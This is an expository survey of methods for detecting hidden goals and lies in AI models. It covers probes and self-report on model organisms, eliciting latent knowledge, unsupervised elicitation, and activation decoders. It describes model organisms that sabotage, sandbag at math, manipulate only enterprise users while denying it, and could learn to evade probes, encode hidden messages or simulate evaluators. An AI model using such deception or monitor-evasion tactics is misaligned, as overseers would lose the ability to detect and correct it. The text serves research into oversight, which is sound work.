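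| Hidden behavior | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Recall, probe | Recall, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at math | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
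| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.908 | 0.913 | 40% | 39% |

For a typical organism, the probe missed more than half of the lies. The 94% recall that the paper highlights is for Bird Labs alone.

The policy's own answer probabilities also worked as well as the probe. This is possible partly because self-report is nearly a linear probe. After the last layer, the policy scores each possible token with a weighted sum of its final activations. The difference between log p(No) and log p(Yes) is the difference between two of these sums, so it is also a weighted sum of those activations. Its weights come from the policy's ordinary training, not from examples of lies.

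So these organisms' output probabilities contained information that they were lying, even when they replied "Yes". For denials like these, a critic with access to token probabilities gains little on average from reading the other activations, although which method works better varies a lot between organisms. This result doesn't extend to the agent tests, where the best probe caught more sabotage than self-report did for every agent at a 1% false-positive rate. A policy under pressure to deny its goals convincingly might also learn to lower the probability of "No". Whether it could hide the lie from a probe as easily depends on how it is trained.

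The math organism was the hardest for both methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no math. After they had it answer a math question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This is consistent with their explanation, but the bad answer also put evidence of the behavior into the transcript, which made the denial closer to a contextual falsehood. AUROCs rose for all eight organisms when they added an example of the hidden behavior.

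### A goal that is active for only some users

Unlike the other organisms, the Bird Labs organism has a line in its system prompt identifying the user as an enterprise or free customer. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors to enterprise customers and in none to free customers, for whom training kept its behavior close to the original model's. It denied to both groups that it had a hidden goal.

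The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the enterprise denials and 0.745 on the free-tier denials. At the same threshold, it flagged 2% of the free-tier denials, about the same rate as for honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different *persona*, or character, for each kind of customer, and that the free-tier persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

If so, the free-tier denial may not be a lie, and the probe may be working correctly. But someone who tests the model only as a free customer will still get a reassuring result, even though the model manipulates other users. The goal stays dormant until the input triggers it, like the server agent's reaction to a particular customer's name. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes can't yet support ambitious audits before deployment, because an auditor would have to know how to bring out the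 persona that has the goal. Monitoring the model while it serves enterprise customers would avoid this problem, because the goal is active then.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers reach different conclusions about denials from largely the same organisms. In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe did better on the four organisms with assorted goals and on the two gender organisms, but slightly worse on the math organism.

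The probes differ in both training data and architecture. Cooney and colleagues trained on a narrow set of questions about cities and read one layer at one token. To separate these factors, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS. Their median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers tested. At the worst of these layers, the larger dataset gave no improvement over Did-You-Lie. At the best, the dataset and the remaining differences account for at most 0.11 of the 0.19 gap, and the architecture accounts for the rest. The 0.11 may be too high because the researchers used the test results to identify the best layer.

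In this comparison, the organism's reasoning stayed in the transcript, and the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. The axial probe may therefore have benefited from a goal the organism had just stated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the axial probe's median fell to 0.91, and the simple average of six linear probes reached 0.90. The follow-up question may concentrate the relevant information at one token, leaving less for a larger probe to find elsewhere.

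The papers also disagree partly because Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize AUROC. The Did-You-Lie and Apollo probes had the same median AUROC on the organisms, 0.75, but balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.52. The newer result, 40% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, converts to a balanced accuracy of roughly (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65.

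Even that comparison may favor the newer probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for each organism from its own honest answers on the test. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of answers to general instructions would trigger an alarm, then applied it to questions about hidden goals. Their appendix on the Apollo probe shows how much such choices affect the results, and the comparison in the FIBS paper doesn't isolate that effect.

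The FIBS probes had similar trouble with thresholds carried over from other data. On the answer-key test, thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate produced rates of 20% to 97% for the axial and EFC probes on the two smallest models. The axial probe's rate stayed at or below 7% on most of the larger models. Neither study comes close to fulfilling the strong hope. Together, they suggest that better probes rank lies well above honest answers on many organisms, but that choosing a threshold for an unfamiliar model remains difficult.

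### How many alarms are real

Suppose a critic has 94% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, as the probe did for Bird Labs, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, it would catch 94 lies and flag 1,998 honest answers, so only 4.5% of its 2,092 alarms would be real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = rq / (rq + f(1 − q)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and q is the share of answers that are lies. With the median recall of 40%, the share falls to 2%. For half of the alarms to be real at 94% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

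A stricter threshold usually lowers recall as well. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. (The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts written by another, Gemini. It was therefore a black-box critic of Gemini, and its high AUROC shows that the text contained signs of falsification.)

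A developer could run a probe first, because it takes little compute, and pass the answers it flags to a person or a more compute-intensive text monitor. In the example above, this second critic would examine about 2% of the answers instead of all of them. The arrangement works best when the second critic can check what the agent did, and poorly when the transcript doesn't show whether a flagged denial is true.

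An auditor who suspects a particular model is in a better position, because the same lie should affect many of its answers. If the auditor asks 50 questions about a possible hidden goal, and the probe has 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, a lying model would set off about 20 alarms on average and an honest one about 1. If errors on different questions were independent, an honest model would set off five or more alarms only about 0.3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since whatever makes the probe misread one honest denial may be present in the other 49.

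## Reporter heads and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A probe is trained to detect one thing, such as whether a statement is a lie. A *reporter* is a model or output head that uses another network's activations to answer many questions about that network's knowledge. In 2016, Christiano considered an early reporter, the model C, but doubted that it could interpret unfamiliar activations. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised the further concern that a reporter that could interpret the activations might still learn to tell people what they already believe. Researchers call the problem of training an honest reporter *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

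### A vault with a camera

The 2021 report's main example is a vault full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. The system's main part is a *predictor*, a network that takes recent video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video would rate best.

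If some actions let a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video may look as good as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor would struggle to predict this video correctly without taking the photograph into account, so its activations should contain the information people need, which is that the camera is showing a photograph.

Christiano and colleagues add the reporter as a second output head. It uses the activations of the shared layers, which infer what is happening, to answer questions asked in plain language. To train it, people label scenes they fully understand, such as ones where a weaker AI clumsily tampers with the camera. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes people don't understand.

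Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* extracts only the actions and the predicted video from that state, and infers what a person would conclude from seeing them. The table shows how each answers "Is the diamond on its pedestal?"

| Scene | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set |
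|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph whose edge shows | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | No | No | Yes | No |

If both reporters give the correct label a probability of 1, their penalty on every training scene is −log 1 = 0, so the labels don't favor either one. But labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If 1,000 training scenes include five perfect photographs that people label "yes", the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 995.

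### The same problem for a critic

Suppose a company trains a reporter on human reviewers' judgments to detect whether each command from its server agent serves a harmful plan. The reviewers judge the obvious cases correctly, and so does a reporter that simulates them. Then the agent, as part of a harmful plan, switches off the log with a command that reviewers would take for routine maintenance. The reporter classifies the command as harmless because the reviewers would. It performs like a black-box critic even though it has access to the activations that produced the command.

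The company's question is also harder than the question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues focus on concrete facts about the outside world and avoid asking what an AI system is trying to do or whether it is lying. The company could do the same by asking whether the log will still be running after the command. An honest answer would expose the sabotage without settling what the agent intended.

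Training on checkable cases doesn't always produce a simulator. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes usually ranked model organisms' false denials of a hidden goal as more suspicious than honest denials with similar wording.

### Testing proposals on paper

Christiano and colleagues evaluate training methods through a game. One player proposes a method, and the other describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely but must be possible, and the reporter must be plainly wrong about something in the predictor's latent knowledge. They set this standard because a method that works on current systems might fail as systems become more capable, perhaps too quickly for anyone to find a replacement.

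The counterexamples that follow are therefore worst-case arguments, which show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail. Most of them assume that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them by the counterexamples they face.

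One way to separate the two reporters is to label scenes that would fool an observer. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could discover. An operator tampers with it through vulnerability 9 and labels the scene. An observer checks vulnerabilities 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A simulator of this observer would get the scene wrong. But a better simulator, one that imitates an extremely thorough person, could check all 100. It would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

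AI assistants could try to teach people the missing physics, but explaining what a network has learned may take much more computation than training it to make good predictions. People could instead search directly for the model of the world that would let them predict best, but that model might not contain diamonds, only quantities that people have no names for. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. In that case, even someone who could see the predictor's whole state would not know which parts answer the question.

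### Penalizing the simulator

If better labels can't make training favor the translator over the human simulator, a penalty on complexity might. A human simulator has to model how people reason, while a translator only needs a way to translate the concepts in the questions, so the penalty should favor the translator when the predictor is small. Suppose simulation takes 1 million parameters and translation takes 100,000. The simulator's size depends on people, so it stays the same as predictors grow. If the translator's size grows in proportion to the predictor, a predictor 20 times larger needs a translator with 2 million parameters, and the penalty then favors the simulator.

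A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, and the translator can reuse that work, whereas the simulator has to work through the scene again as a person would. The penalty fails if the training scenes require only easy human reasoning, because simulating that reasoning takes a fixed amount of computation, and looking up a fact in an enormous predictor may take more. But Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of hard scenes would give the translator a lasting advantage.

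Another penalty applies when the reporter reads late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to represent the theft before it can compute the final video, so a translator could stop reading early, while a simulator would have to wait for the video. But the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. Suppose a thief hacks the camera on Monday and decides on Tuesday whether to take the diamond. Once the predictor has processed Monday's events, it can determine that nobody will notice a theft, but not whether there will be one. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so gets a lower penalty than one that waits to establish whether the diamond is safe.

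A simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, while a translator depends on the details of one. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. If the predictor has a short description, this check adds little complexity.

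People could also compare a reporter's answers across scenes. They might become suspicious if it reports tampering when the photograph slips but not in a nearly identical scene where the photograph stays up. But a more elaborate simulator could produce answers that pass every consistency check people know how to apply. It is an open question whether this would take more work than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it might not, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

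A related proposal, from Sam Marks, is to penalize a reporter during training for giving very different answers when the predictor's activations are nearly the same. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The translator reports a theft every time, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" at the first attempt that the camera misses. The penalty would discourage that switch. But nearly identical activations may represent very different facts. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, two opposite states might differ only by the word "not".

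Many machine learning researchers hope a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would require a larger change. Several prize entries applied this idea by proposing to train a reporter on a simple predictor, for which translation is easiest, and then update both in small steps. This could fail if the predictor develops a new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter might then need a smaller change to simulate people for the new part than to learn a second translation. The resulting reporter would be honest about some facts and dishonest about others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

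### Making the answers depend on the predictor's state

When two states lead to the same actions and video, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, even if the diamond is gone in one of them. Rewarding reporters whose answers change with the state would seem to discourage this, but a simulator could still earn the reward by using the state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw a normal video would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5%. The simulator could turn the activations into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and answer "stolen" whenever that number is below 0.05. Its answers would then depend on the state without indicating whether the diamond is still there.

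A stricter reward would require the answers to be useful, for example by helping a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. Training might then lead the two systems to develop a code. The choice between "The diamond is safe" and "The diamond remains safe" can carry one bit of information. Restricting answers to yes or no would prevent this, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't answer, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Ten such answers could encode 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages. Consistency checks would make such a code harder to use, so the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by assuming that an efficient code exists despite these checks.

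Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to change the predictor's state as well as describe it. A person starts with a scene in which the diamond is safe and asks what would follow if a thief had taken it without changing the video. Software finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter answer "stolen". It then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and asks the reporter other questions about the scene. The person specified the theft, so they know roughly what the answers should be even though the video hides it. A simulator that relies on the video can answer "stolen" only if the change also alters the video, which the person would notice.

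One difficulty is that the predictor may spread each fact across its whole state, leaving no small change that removes only the diamond. The reporter could also fake the intervention by reserving a few activations for messages and simulating an ordinary observer as long as those activations look normal. If the software writes "the diamond was stolen" into them, the reporter simulates a person who has been told about the theft. Writing the message may be a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's representation of the vault, so the search would choose it, and the reporter's later answers would all be consistent with each other.

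### Interpretations that fit by accident

Even a reporter that always translates the predictor's state may match the word "diamond" to the wrong part of that state, because the training labels determine only which answers must be true.

Suppose a predictor has 4,000 units, each on or off at random, and there are 10 labeled scenes. A unit that has nothing to do with the diamond matches all 10 labels with probability 1/2¹⁰, so about four units will match by accident. With 20 labels, probably none will. But if the reporter can also check whether two units agree, it has about 8 million pairs to choose from, and about eight of them will match all 20 labels. More labels would rule out these pairs too, but a more flexible reporter has more combinations available. At the extreme, the reporter could be a human simulator that works out what a person would say and then finds a reading of the state that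 makes this true.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a result of this kind for *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change the activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network perfectly. In its experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. The maps also worked on new data, so success on new examples doesn't prove that an interpretation is right.

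*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can fail. Suppose someone adds a neuron to an English language model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but its output connects to nothing. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two. Interventions then seem to show that the model chooses between singular and plural verbs by gender, writing "the man is" but "the woman are".

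Sutter and colleagues found such a map for a real model, pythia-1b, without adding a neuron. They also found one for a rule that researchers had considered plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that models may have an internal variable for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues could switch off the supposed variable through two dimensions, changing the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model apparently didn't need the variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

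These experiments show that an intervention test can give a false positive in a real network, even if the network wasn't trained to deceive, though they don't involve reporters. If an intervention on Cooney and colleagues' gender organism changed the French *contente* to *content*, this would be weaker evidence of a belief than it appears, because the intervention might have linked a direction that only records gender to one that only controls the adjective. A critic should also check whether deleting the relevant activations disrupts the behavior.

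### What grading the answers can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of the argument about the vault into theorems. Let Y be the fact that a question asks about. In their definition, the answer y is *honest* if

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where P is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An evaluator rewards the answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that aren't human.

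Their first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Their second result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may still produce a simulator if the method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in a training set but would overlook subtler bugs in other programs. An agent trained on these labels could learn either to find bugs or to predict what the engineer would say.

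The second theorem is a worst-case result, because it shows that a simulator is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias might lead to honesty. The theorem also doesn't depend on ontology mismatch, since Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

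The theorem covers any feedback that depends only on behavior, so it also applies to white-box critics graded only on their answers. A reporter with access to activations can still use them merely to recover the visible text. To avoid the problem, the grading has to take internal computation into account, as the penalties on complexity and computation time are meant to do. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide such feedback but don't propose a particular one.

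*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and then asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Prize entrants had suggested similar schemes in 2022. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than those in training, or behave badly when asked for a level of quality it had never seen.

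### Searching for truth without labels

Without human labels, a reporter has no human judgments to copy. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a linear probe without telling it which statements are true. The method adds "Yes" and then "No" to a question about each statement, and the probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

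(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The probe therefore looks for something definite that reverses when the answer does, as truth should. (The method first subtracts the average activations for "Yes" and for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply detect the added word.)

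Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) outperformed direct questioning across ten datasets, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project built on it. But many features besides truth also flip when a statement is negated. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS could instead learn whether a character mentioned in the prompt agreed with a statement. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt, and found that probes could often still recover the correct answer.

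More recent work has applied unsupervised methods to much more capable models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On a test of common misconceptions and on school math problems, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The paper also uses the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, but the results are strong evidence that models contain usable knowledge they can learn to express without human labels.

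Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests overstate how well unsupervised elicitation works. They tested CCS, other probes and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models, using data more like the problems people would want a reporter for.

In the first tests, the data contained a feature that was easier for the methods to find than truth. Each math problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were true. Almost all the methods sorted the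 statements by political leaning instead, even though the prompt was about factual correctness.

In another test, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be for a critic of real agents. None of the methods that used these examples reached an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's result is encouraging for Christiano and colleagues' original plan of training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. However, a probe trained on the same number comparisons was among the methods that confused truth with political leaning.

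Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. The methods were roughly as confident on the opinions as on the math. A reporter might likewise answer confidently about a policy's intentions even when the policy has nothing definite enough to count as an intention.

CCS also has trouble with long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually labeled questions better than chance when nothing came before them. On questions relevant to a long preceding conversation, it usually did worse than chance, tending to mark true answers as false. A critic of agents would have to read activations from transcripts often much longer than a single question.

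These researchers could recognize such failures because they had the correct labels and had only withheld them from the methods. A company without labels could not check this way. If its probe split an agent's statements neatly into two groups, the company would struggle to tell whether the probe had separated true statements from false ones, or statements a reviewer would accept from ones the reviewer would reject.

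## Decoders that answer questions about activations in words

A probe detects only what its training labels define. Suppose a critic has a probe for lying but now needs to check whether the server agent plans to switch off the log. It would need new labeled examples to train another probe. An *activation decoder* is a language model that takes activations as input and writes about them, so the critic could ask it what the agent is about to do. But a language model can write a plausible answer even when the activations don't contain one.

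### Putting activations into a second model

Every layer of a language model works on lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers can move activations from one model into another. They run the policy on some text and save its activations at chosen tokens. Then they give a second model a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question. As the second model processes the placeholders, they replace its activations there with the policy's, or add the policy's to them. The second model can then attend to the placeholders as it writes its answer.

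A copy of the policy can sometimes answer questions about the policy's activations without further training, but its early layers normally receive token embeddings, not activations from the middle of a network. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained the copy. They needed activations paired with questions whose answers they already knew, so they gave the policy instructions and asked the copy about them. For example, a prompt might read "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" In part of the data, they kept only the activations from the second sentence, which still contain some information about the first because attention carries it forward. The copy receives these activations with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and is trained to answer "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, inserted them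 at the very start of the copy, and trained it on 16,732 examples.

Their decoder uncovered hidden system prompts from the activations of the user's message alone, and was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which was given both the message and the policy's reply. However, a system prompt is an easy kind of private information to uncover, like the hidden instructions in Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests.

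In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for more general use. These *activation oracles* learn from Pan and colleagues' data, from seven classification datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and from a third task, in which the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came just before or after them. The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples, and it makes up about 600,000 of the million examples in the training set.

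Karvonen and colleagues add each activation v to the placeholder's own numbers h, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, then an activation v = (0, 20) is scaled to (0, 5) and added to h, giving h′ = (3, 9). The scaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

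### Secrets learned in training

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on policies that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Karvonen's team had trained each oracle only on the original model, which had no secret, so the oracle's own weights couldn't contain one.

In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions that arrived in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. A black-box method did better on this second test by having the policy continue a user message that begins with words like "The secret is". Base64 can also be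 decoded without a key, so a text critic could read the instruction directly.

In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, such as risky investment tips. An auditing agent using the oracle scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method. This score meant that the agent had identified the subject of the training but had not noticed that anything was wrong with the model. The oracles equaled or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of the four tests. They also made many wrong guesses, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

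### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A question-answering decoder can learn only from activations about which researchers already know something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement by training two models together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, h, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Both models learn to minimize the average of

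‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by supervised training, because the original activation is the correct output. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It might write several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions earn more reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

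This training uses no questions or labels, so a description can mention something nobody suspected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied and, in one conversation, before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. An unprompted mention of Russian is also stronger evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests the answer.

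But the objective rewards descriptions only for helping the reconstructor, so they don't have to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a code, as a reporter and its partner might in the vault example. Some early runs did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from ordinary language. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points, or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their plain meaning.

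The descriptions still contain many false details. One wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean history cited a particular chronicle. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to check individual claims. Researchers could establish all this by comparing the descriptions with the text. A critic would want the decoder to reveal what the policy was thinking, and researchers have no record of that to compare the descriptions with.

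### Answering from the input

If a decoder outputs that the server agent plans to switch off the log, it may have decoded that plan from the agent's activations. It may instead have recovered the agent's instructions from the activations and guessed what an agent with those instructions would do, much as a human simulator recovers the video and infers what a person would think. Activation oracles get extensive practice at recovering the input, because their main training task is predicting nearby text. A decoder may also have guessed the answer without using the activations at all.

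A decoder can also draw a conclusion that the policy never drew. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the same research, gives the example of a policy that represents several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle that reads those facts may make the inference itself and report it as the policy's belief.

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether decoders reveal anything beyond the input. The paper starts with questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, it gives the same questions to a model that sees the input text but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

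| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained decoder | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model reading the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Pan and colleagues had reported gains of 38.2 points over earlier decoders and 32.2 over linear probes on questions of this type. All of those methods read activations, so the comparison couldn't show that the text alone was enough to answer the questions.

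Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations and passed its imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. Accuracy again averaged 0.64. A decoder that only recovered the input could therefore have scored just as well, though this doesn't prove that the trained decoder worked that way.

Li and colleagues' third test used facts that only the policy had learned. They invented people with a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the policy on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, and the trained decoder got 72% of the countries right. It had no access to the biographies, but it could have inferred the countries from the names. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, the decoder's accuracy on food, drink, music, sport and board games was at most 8%, and its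 answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the policy had learned. When the attributes were invented too, the decoder got nothing right.

The last result arose partly because the decoder would have had to write names it had never seen. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on similar biographies first. It still scored zero, while a linear probe on the policy's activations reached 25%, against 10% for guessing. The probe's task was easier, since it chose from at most ten options, but its score shows that the activations contained some of the facts the decoder failed to report.

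Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. They gave the policy only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about Maria's favorite food or board game. On the open models, accuracy was about 14%, up from 5% for an untrained decoder, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Reconstructing the sentence can't explain this improvement, because the sentence doesn't mention food and the shuffling makes the name useless as a clue. Some of the improvement might come from trained oracles being better at naming a plausible food. Giving the same oracle activations from a model that had never learned the biographies would show how much.

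The fine-tuned policies themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A decoder's low score may therefore partly reflect how the policy stored the facts.

### Identical words, different states

The secret-word and biography tests show that decoders can sometimes extract private information. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) got much worse results when they tried the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to those of a critic.

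In their strictest test, Qwen3-32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in both cases. The oracle received activations from identical words that the policy had written in different situations. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never correctly said what was missing. (A text critic with the whole prompt could have seen this for itself, so the test measures how well the oracle reads activations, not whether it would improve a critic's verdict.)

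In another test, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why the policy was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were both specific and correct. When they excluded cases that a language model could work out from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then changed an earlier mistake in some of the transcripts without changing the words that the oracle read. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words.

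The oracles also tended to give answers that would be hard to prove wrong. On reasoning problems in mathematics, physics and logic, a judge classified 49.4% of their answers as vague or generic.

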